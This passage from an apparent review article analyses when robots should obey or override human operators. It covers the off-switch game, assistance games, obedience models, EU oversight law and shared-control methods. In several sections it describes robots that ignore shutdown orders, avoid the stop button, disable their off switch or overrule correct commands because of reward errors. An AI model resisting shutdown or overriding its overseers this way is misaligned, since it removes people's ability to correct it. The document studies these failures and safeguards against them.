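However, a robot's confidence can be misplaced. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to an action being good when the true probability is 0.6, and its human errs 20% of the time. By the robot's own calculation it should act at once, but acting yields −0.2 on average, while deferring would yield 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. This supports the argument that a robot should obey because its model may be wrong. Designers might respond by making the robot less sure of itself, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most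 useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robots less useful, and their usefulness fell more steeply when they had more actions to choose from.

### Humans who err, cost time or see less

Assuming an equal error rate for good and bad actions is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human as noisily rational, which means the human errs less when more is at stake. At β = 1, this human permits the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.34 in the first case, where the robot should defer, and 0.68 in the second, where it should act at once. Almost all the loss in the second case comes from the human stopping good actions.

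If the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human permits the action, and E[π′], a rough measure of the human's rationality, is the average rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because those corrections are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were. The robot does better by deferring if it is uncertain enough and the human responds strongly enough to the value of the action.

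In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) considered the assumptions of Gaussian beliefs and noisy rationality typically unrealistic. They worked out what the robot would do for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and showed that its choice depends on only five statistics. Their analysis extends the game to people who make systematic mistakes, but using it still requires values for those statistics.

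Later work also stopped assuming that using human attention has no drawback. In the second worked case, even a human who makes no errors improves the result by only 0.10, so the robot should not ask when the harm from interrupting exceeds that amount. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, leaving aside the problem of learning what the human wants.

Other researchers examined mistakes by the robot's designers. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. Carey built scenarios in which an error in the robot's description of possible rewards removed its incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argued for systems that would obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such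 as that one small, verified module works correctly, so that safety would not depend on the robot's entire set of beliefs. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) list conditions that together guarantee that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should. One condition is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which an operator violates by accidentally hitting the stop button.

The robot may have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the robot's deference depends on which sources of information it has as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is.

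The variant closest to the ledge example is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), in which each side may know something the other does not. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

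| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to permit the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

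Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, or can be told everything the other has observed, that side can make every decision without loss. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could choose correctly every time, for an average of 2. This supports the reply that the vehicle should show its operator the drop and then obey. But giving the human only a little more information, or the robot a little less, can make the robot defer less often under the best policy, even though more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff.

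*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines private information with penalties for asking and overseeing. In its simplest case, a proposal is harmful only if the robot's information and the human's are both unfavourable, as when the vehicle has detected a drop and the operator knows that someone is trapped below. The robot should ask only when its own information is unfavourable. If it asked every time, it would interrupt the human more often, and the human could no longer infer anything from being asked. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the partially observable game to many rounds. In every round before shutdown, the robot must meet a condition for accepting human control.

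All these games support deference only under certain conditions, and in the basic game the robot judges whether those conditions hold. They also concern whether the human lets the robot carry out its own proposal. In the worked cases, a human who wrongly says "stop" loses at most 1, while an operator who wrongly says "forward" at the ledge may lose the vehicle. The argument is therefore much stronger for obeying commands to stop than for obeying every command.

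### The human as leader in shared autonomy

Current work on shared autonomy usually defends human leadership on practical grounds. Farhadi and colleagues argue that robots often lack common sense and a detailed understanding of human values. They add that a human leader keeps someone accountable, preserves the user's sense of controlling their own actions, and can step in when the robot goes wrong. They describe the leader's job as mainly setting goals, making strategic decisions and monitoring the robot, so a human can lead without the robot executing every movement of the joystick.

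*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which discusses robots and other physical AI systems in critical infrastructure, recommends that humans keep authority over high-consequence decisions and be able to override a system that misreads a physical anomaly. It also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) takes a similar position with Flip-Team, in which the robot works alone but a human can override it.

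These arguments assume that the operator will notice when something is wrong. Interviewees in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warn against treating human oversight as a cure-all, since overseers can misjudge a system's decisions, partly because it is not always clear how the system reached them.

### Legal requirements for human override

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets this as requiring a person who can actually override the system, not just one who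 is present. Article 14 does not require the system to carry out every order a person gives.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

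Many robots are legally machinery, which the amendment treats separately. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply from 2 August 2028. They will cover only AI whose purpose or failure affects safety, in machines already subject to the rules on third-party assessment. The department expects few current products to be covered. Social Europe criticises the delay because nobody yet knows how fully the safeguards will carry over.

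The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Its text (EUR-Lex, 2026) gives the stop control priority over the start controls. With limited exceptions, it also requires an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must also allow correction at all times to keep them safe.

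Other commands do not have this priority. The regulation requires control systems to prevent reasonably foreseeable human errors from creating hazards. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor orders an action. If those functions include stopping at a drop, the machine must still stop there when ordered to continue.

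## The view that the robot should act on what the operator wants

On this view, a command is evidence of the operator's purpose, and the robot should serve that purpose even when the command does not. The idea dates back to at least 1970, when Warren Teitelman described "Do What I Mean" software, which corrected programmers' errors by working out what they had meant to write. Milli and colleagues, who later formalized the idea, give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

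### Orders as evidence

In their model, a human supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round both see the situation, the human orders an action, and the robot carries out whichever action it chooses. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on features of the action, such as how long it takes and how much damage it does. The human knows how much weight each feature deserves, while the robot has to learn the weights from the orders. If φ(a) lists the features of action a and θ lists the weights, the reward is

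R(a) = θ · φ(a),

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The human is noisily rational.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward that the robot earns on average compared with obeying:

Δ = expected value of [R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)].

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

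Suppose the tracked vehicle comes to one ledge after another, and its operator either wants to keep it undamaged or wants it on the lower floor as fast as possible. As before, the better command is worth 2, the worse one 0, and β is 1, so each command multiplies the odds of the goal it serves by 7.4. The software starts with even odds. After the operator has stopped the vehicle at three ledges, the odds are about 403 to 1 that they want to keep it undamaged. If they press "forward" at the fourth ledge, the odds fall to 55 to 1, and the software still stops the vehicle, which saves it from damage if the key press was a slip.

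### When disobeying pays

The robot that does best on average works out how probable each set of weights is, given the orders so far, and picks the best action for the average of those weights. Milli and colleagues proved that its autonomy advantage is at least zero in every round. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so if its probabilities are right, it disobeys only when disobeying is worth more on average.

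They also proved that this robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational human's latest order is the best action under every set of weights consistent with the orders so far, so the robot has no reason to do anything else.

Methods that estimate the weights with less computation also work, provided that their estimates converge on the truth. In the long run they all reach the largest possible advantage, which is the gap between the best order and the one the operator gives. In the ledge example, an operator at β = 1 gives the better command 88% of the time and earns 1.76 per round, which leaves 0.24 to gain. An operator at β = 2 gives it 73% of the time and earns 1.46, which leaves 0.54. A robot therefore has more to gain from overruling a less reliable operator, but it takes longer to learn from one, because at β = 2 each command multiplies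 the odds by only 2.7. Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed both effects. As the robot learned, its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when the order was the best available.

### The first order

A robot that has received only one order knows very little, and its owner would probably want it to follow that order even if it is unsure the order is right. The robot most likely to do so uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. If its designers cap the size of the weights, this robot will follow a first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would. A robot that also takes prior expectations into account may refuse a first order that conflicts with them.

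Another reason Milli and colleagues give for preferring the maximum-likelihood robot to the "optimal" one is that it is robust to a wrong β. But a wrong β is harmless only if all the evidence is equally noisy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that modelling the person's level of rationality is important for robots that learn from several kinds of feedback. An operator may answer questions carefully but handle a joystick clumsily, and software that assumes the same noise in both will give the joystick input too much weight.

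Even the maximum-likelihood robot refuses some first orders. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights on the two features sum to more than zero, and the first is best if they sum to less than zero. If they sum to zero, all three actions tie. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a robot that acts on estimated weights will never carry it out. If a vehicle's software described slow, medium and fast driving in this way, the vehicle would never drive at medium speed, however often the operator asked for it. The operator might have a good reason to ask, such as a camera picture that blurs above a certain speed, and the fault would then lie in the software's list of features.

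### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong list of features. In each run, they drew ten weights at random. Each round offered ten actions with random feature values, and β was 2. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list, and they still reached the maximum advantage. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been. Their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. They advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

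The ledge example shows how a missing feature does harm. Suppose the operator has stopped at three ledges and presses "forward" at the fourth because somebody is calling for help from below. If the software tracks damage and time but has no feature for trapped people, it cannot distinguish this order from the earlier slip. The odds are again 55 to 1, so the vehicle stays where it is.

To detect such gaps, Milli and colleagues test whether the maximum-likelihood robot would follow a first order. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights from the current order alone, as if that order were the first, and checks whether it would have followed it. If it would have followed clearly fewer than 100% of the orders, features are probably missing, and the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its estimates. In the simulations, this robot did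 better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

The test works best when the robot is missing many features. A robot with only one of the ten features can justify only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so eight of the ten possible orders would reveal the problem. A robot with nine of the ten features would always pass, because with ten actions and nine random features, each possible order has some set of weights that justifies it.

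*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a more gradual test for a robot arm. The software estimates the person's noise level along with their preferences. If the person's input looks almost random under every preference the software can represent, it treats its set of possible preferences as inadequate. For example, a person may keep pushing the arm down to carry a cup close to the table when the software has no feature for distance from the table, and the robot then learns very little from the push. A user study in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the conference paper that this work extends, found that the method significantly reduced unintended learning without hindering learning from relevant corrections.

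The two tests lead to different behaviour when a robot cannot explain an order. Milli's robot becomes more obedient, while Bobu's learns less from the order. A vehicle could do both by driving over the ledge as ordered without inferring that its operator prefers ledges. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a rich set of possible preferences can explain almost any single input, and so may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. This weakens the advice to add features, since surplus features make a robot more obedient but also make any features still missing harder to detect.

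The operator's behaviour may also fail to reveal the weight of a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations cannot show whether a person considers a feature unimportant or was not paying attention to it. The robot in that work describes in plain language the preferences it has inferred, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies how a robot should resolve doubt about such features.

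### Carey's objection

The theorem that autonomy never does worse than obedience on average holds only if the robot's probabilities are right. Carey constructed a game in which a programming error makes them wrong. The human's preference, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because it calculates that action to be worth at least 2. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human orders.

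Carey then tried several ways of adding a shutdown command.

| Arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to follow a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Shutdown is hard-coded and the robot cannot avoid it | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Shutdown is hard-coded, but the robot can avoid situations where the human can order it | Avoids them | No |
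| The robot also earns a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working robot also does | No, the result is 0 |
| Shutdown earns what the robot would have expected from continuing, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids it | No |

The figure of 0.9 comes from ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0.

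Carey also found a weakness in the ten-order test. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. For instance, the vehicle's software might have a single category, "go down", for ramps and ledges. It would not detect the problem from ten orders to drive down ramps.

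One reply is that the result depends on the numbers. If the robot is faulty with probability p, the best average the human can get without a shutdown command is 1.5 − 25.5p, which is positive when p is below about 6%. At a fault rate of 5%, that average is about 0.2, compared with 0.95 for the hard-coded shutdown. The reply therefore shows that an autonomous robot can be worth having, but not that the shutdown command is unnecessary.

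Defenders can also say that any safeguard fails if its programmers get it wrong. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but checking the small shutdown module he proposes is far easier than checking everything a robot assumes about human preferences. Milli and colleagues take a similar position. In the long term, they want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but for now they want robots to err on the side of obedience because the models are bound to contain mistakes.

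Making the robot uncertain about its goals helps only while the uncertainty lasts. A comment on the LessWrong post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes an AI system that has become convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If the user asks for chocolate, the system may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

Later designs separate the incentive to accept shutdown from the preferences the robot learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* scores deference separately and ranks that score above the task reward, so task success can never outweigh it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives an agent that accepts the shutdown signal the reward it would have earned by rejecting it, plus a bonus. This resembles the compensation that Carey found fragile, but with the bonus the agent is no longer indifferent. Under the first design, a sign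 error in the task reward would do less harm, although a sign error in the deference score could be as dangerous as the one in Carey's game.

### Operators who are consistently wrong

Milli's model treats errors as random, but mistakes often are not. Suppose the vehicle's camera points too high, so the operator does not see the first three ledges and presses "forward" at each. The vehicle obeys because it is still in its trial period, and it survives the drops. Under the model, the odds are now 403 to 1 that the operator wants it to go over ledges. After a technician fixes the camera, the operator sees the drop at the next ledge and presses "stop". The odds fall only to 55 to 1, so if the trial period has ended, the vehicle drives over the edge, whereas an obedient vehicle would have stopped. The arithmetic is the same as in the example where the software caught a slip, but here the vehicle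 overrides the only correct order the operator gave.

Researchers disagree about how much damage a wrong model of the operator does in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny difference between real and assumed behaviour can produce an enormous error in the inferred weights. Their proof requires a person whose biases affect precisely the actions that the robot happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under milder conditions they found a limit:

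expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from the model, and c is a constant that is larger when behaviour reveals the weights more precisely. Halving D therefore halves the largest possible error. The main condition is, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but in their experiments, which included human data from *Lunar Lander*, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the weights.

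Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the noisily rational model tolerates more kinds of error than the model of a flawless human. But no standard model tolerates a wrong assumption about how actions lead to results, or about how heavily the person discounts the future. The *Lunar Lander* players who seemed to expect a slower game are an example of the first problem. So even if a wrong β is harmless, other errors in the model may not be.

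Milli's proofs about the repeated game also assume that each round does not affect the next. That is reasonable for a robot that makes coffee, but a vehicle's fall from a ledge may end the mission. An advantage that builds up over hundreds of orders is no use if the vehicle breaks during the first ten, when the test requires it to obey.

The model also assumes that the human and the robot have the same information about their surroundings. If the operator knows of a ramp that the sensors have missed, the command "forward" carries information about the floor, but Milli's robot can interpret it only as a preference or a slip. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, by contrast, the assistant learns something about the computer from the human's answer.

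Finally, on this view, the robot's only aim is to serve the operator. If a driver wants to speed through a crossing and cares little about pedestrians, a robot that infers this correctly will help the driver do so. Protecting pedestrians requires a limit that does not come from the driver's preferences.

### Assistance games

This view and the off-switch game share a broader theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. Both can act and both see the state of the world, but only the human knows θ. The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, so a robot that sees its owner wanting coffee learns to fetch coffee for the owner, not to want it for itself. Milli's supervision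 model is a restricted case in which the human gives orders and only the robot acts.

Allowing the human to act changes what counts as an error, because a person may choose a worse action in order to teach. In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, two paperclips are worth 1.04, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer a preference for them and make 90, worth 46.8. If it sees one of each, it will infer that the human has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.04 at first but gains 3.2 when the robot acts. A robot that dismissed that choice as a mistake would miss what it shows about the human's preferences.

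Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot that interprets actions too literally can be impossible to correct. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants A must place a block at the side, and one who wants B is equally likely to choose either position. Seeing a block placed at the side doubles the robot's odds for A. If the robot initially gave A a probability of 20%, this rises only to 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot completes B by placing its block at the side. The human cannot get A whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third.

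Their remedy is a robot that expects the human to be sending a signal. Such a robot reasons that a human who wanted B would have placed a block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean A. If the human is perfectly rational, this works from any starting probability. But if the operator is fallible, a robot this confident would take one misplaced block as proof of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work has questioned such robots for depending on whether people mean to teach. They reply that the robot still becomes more responsive to human actions, which gives the person more control.

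For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except in very small cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to one with a single decision-maker and hidden information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this problem exponentially easier to solve and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft in a setting with more than 10^400 possible goals.

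Training the assistant required a model of the human player, and the standard models matched real players poorly. A simulated player that was approximately noisily rational completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. A model that combined imitation of real players with planning completed 44%, and this model was used to train the assistant. People who played with the assistant needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them. These results are the best evidence so far that a robot can act usefully on what an imperfect person wants. But the experimenters chose the house, so the players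 always knew their goal, and a wrong block was easy to remove.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let preferences change from round to round. Their algorithms earn about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as play continues. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computing problems that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same. They assume the human always knows the current preference and follows a prescribed algorithm, so the guarantee does not cover slips or mistakes.

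### Inferring what the operator believes

*BASIS* (2026) drops the assumption that the operator is well informed. It tests AI assistants on requests that rest on a false belief. In one case, a user misunderstands the cause of an error message about a missing software module. Carrying out the request as given leaves the error in place, because the assistant needs to switch to a different software environment. The benchmark scores the assistant on both its solution and whether it identifies the false belief.

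A robot can also compare its own map of the surroundings with an estimate of what the person believes. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) looks for objects that are too far from where the person believes them to be. A language model then selects those that matter for the current activity, and the robot tells the person about them. A vehicle with this ability could warn its operator about the ledge without first working out whether they wanted to drive over it.

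The timing of the warning also matters. In *MindHelper* (2026), the robot says nothing about a person's false belief until the belief blocks the person's task. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. Waiting spares people needless interruptions, and the man loses only the time he spends on a short search. At a ledge, the operator's false belief does not block the task until the vehicle has already fallen, so the software would have to predict the harm and warn the operator beforehand.

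## Correcting the operator's input during motion

A joystick sends a robot many small inputs every second, and few of them are exactly right. Shared-control methods treat these inputs as imperfect evidence of a goal, such as a cup the operator wants to grasp, and adjust the robot's motion while the operator is still steering. Questioning or refusing each doubtful input would make the robot impossible to steer.

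### Goal inference and blending

Most of these methods start with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, which the software updates after every input, as in the earlier ledge calculations. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) count only the operator's inputs as evidence, not the resulting motion. Otherwise the robot would treat its own assistance as evidence and keep raising the probability of goals it already rated as likely.

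Blending then combines the two sides:

u = (1 − a) × h + a × r

Here h is the operator's input, r is the robot's action for the most likely goal, and a is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. This share usually depends on the robot's confidence about the goal.

Suppose the tracked vehicle could be heading for a doorway straight ahead or a ramp directly to its right, with equal probability. The operator pushes the joystick 30 degrees to the right of the doorway. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, score an input by the angle θ between it and the action the robot would take for each goal:

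P(input) ∝ exp(k × cos θ),

where a larger k makes each input count for more. The cosine is 0.87 for the doorway and 0.5 for the ramp. At k = 2, the input therefore favours the doorway by about 2.1 to 1, which makes the probabilities 67.5% and 32.5%. If a is the difference between them, it is 0.35. The operator's input has a rightward part of 0.5 and a forward part of 0.87, while the robot's action is 1 forward. The blend is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.32 to the right and 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 = 0.91 forward, so the vehicle moves 20 degrees to the right instead of 30.

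| Identical inputs so far | Probability of the doorway | Robot's share, a | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 0.35 | 20° right |
| 2 | 81.2% | 0.62 | 11° right |
| 5 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 1° right |

The angles in the table apply when the vehicle moves too little between inputs to change them. An operator who wants to reach the doorway but holds the joystick crookedly still gets there in nearly a straight line.

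The formula is simple, but *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that choosing a is usually the hard part, because the right value depends on the task, the robot's uncertainty, and the operator's skill and preferences. Designers disagree about whether a should rise or fall as the robot nears its target. A common rule is a = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the target and D is the distance at which help begins. Under this rule, the robot's share rises as it gets closer and it becomes clearer which object the operator wants.

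*Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) does the opposite, giving the operator more control as the robot nears its goal. The robot had to put a peg into a hole whose position it knew only roughly, and its share of control, a, was 1 minus the probability that it would fail. If the position error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a is 0.98 when the peg is 2 centimetres from where the robot expects the hole to be, 0.84 at 1 centimetre and 0.5 at the expected position. The operator could see the real hole through a camera. Together, the operator and robot tolerated errors more than five times as large as the robot could handle alone.

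Li and colleagues trace the conflict to uncertainty about which object the operator wants and about how accurately the robot can reach it. The first usually shrinks during the approach, while the second matters most at the end, so a sensible rule has to account for both.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, base the robot's share of control on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the goals. They scale entropy from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all goals equally likely) and give the robot a weight of 1 minus the entropy. In the doorway example, this weight is only 0.09 after one input and 0.83 after five, so the robot's share stays low for longer. Their software estimates the goal from the operator's gaze as well as the joystick, and plans several steps ahead while keeping a minimum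 distance from obstacles.

Twenty people used this system to pick items from a crowded container. They took an average of 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two earlier methods that set the robot's role by distance. The robot's average share was 0.68, against 0.23 for the better of the earlier methods, yet participants felt about equally in control with both (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7). That earlier method also needs to know the target in advance.

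Averaging the operator's input with the robot's can produce an unsafe path even when both inputs are safe. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the robot would steer right, the average leads into the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this problem. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a framework for cars, avoids it by choosing either the driver's whole plan or the software's.

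### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending often gives no help until the robot can predict the operator's goal with enough confidence. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, the robot gave no help for 69% of the time because its prediction was too uncertain, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach the confidence needed. By then, people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, a movement that would have been the same for any piece of food.

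Their alternative, hindsight optimisation, looks for actions that are useful whatever the goal turns out to be. For each action, the software estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal and averages these costs by probability:

expected cost(action) = Σ P(goal) × cost(action, goal)

It then takes the action with the lowest average. Suppose there are two doorways ahead, one to the left and one to the right. If the vehicle goes straight on for now, it will need 4 more seconds to reach either. If it turns left, it will need 3 seconds for the left doorway and 7 for the right. At even odds, turning left takes an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 seconds, so the vehicle drives straight on. It turns left once the probability of the left doorway exceeds 75%.

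Hindsight optimization gets its name from the simplifying assumption that the true goal will become known right after the next step. A robot that plans this way never moves just to find out what the operator wants. That is reasonable while the operator keeps steering, since the steering provides new evidence anyway. The method also assumes that the operator's goal stays the same and that the operator steers as if there were no assistance. Its first version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), penalized departures from the operator's input.

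Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in two studies of robot arms. In the first, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joystick less, but they felt more in control with blending. One said of hindsight optimisation, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also tended to prefer blending, although the preference was not statistically significant.

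The second study used a harder task, in which participants had to line up a fork with one of three bites of food using a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. The 22 people in the analysis tried direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and a fully autonomous mode in which the robot chose the bite. They succeeded significantly more often with hindsight optimisation than with blending or direct teleoperation. Full autonomy was fastest, and blending was no faster than direct teleoperation. Participants felt less in control with each step towards autonomy, but this time they liked hindsight optimisation better than blending. They also tended to rank direct teleoperation above full autonomy, though not significantly. One participant complained that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

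People may therefore accept less control when a task is difficult enough. The two studies also used different robots and participants, so task difficulty may not be the explanation.

### Discarding bad actions

Hindsight optimisation needs a list of goals, a model of how the machine moves and a model of the operator. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), by the researchers who studied false beliefs in *Lunar Lander*, describes an assistant that can work without any of these. The software learned by trial and error to estimate Q, the value of each action, from the sensor readings and the operator's current input. The training reward had a fixed part, which penalised things like excessive speed, and a final signal for success or failure.

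The software keeps only the actions whose value satisfies

Q(action) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) × (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions available, and τ is the tolerance, from 0 to 1. From the actions that remain, it executes the one most similar to the operator's input. At τ = 0 it always takes the action it considers best, and at τ = 1 it always obeys.

Suppose that at the ledge, stopping is worth 10, turning along the edge 6, driving forward at half speed 3, and driving forward at full speed 0. The operator orders full speed.

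| Tolerance τ | Lowest value allowed | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Stops |
| 0.5 | 5 | Turns along the edge |
| 0.8 | 2 | Drives over the ledge at half speed |
| 1 | 0 | Drives over the ledge at full speed |

The rule considers only relative values, so it can overrule the operator even when the choice hardly matters. If the four actions were worth 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, then at any tolerance below 1 the software would still overrule an operator who chose the last one.

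Reddy and colleagues first tested the assistant in *Lunar Lander* with simulated pilots based on one that landed successfully 72% of the time. The laggy pilot repeated its previous action 85% of the time, like a person with slow reactions. The noisy pilot acted at random 30% of the time, like a person who hits wrong keys. A third pilot signalled the direction of the landing site but ignored gravity.

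| Pilot | Tolerance τ | Landings, alone → assisted | Crashes, alone → assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 0.8 | 15% → 29% | 75% → 19% |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 15% → 24% | 70% → 16% |
| Ignores gravity | 0.2 | 0% → 6% | 100% → 65% |
| None (software alone) | 0 | 3% | 16% |

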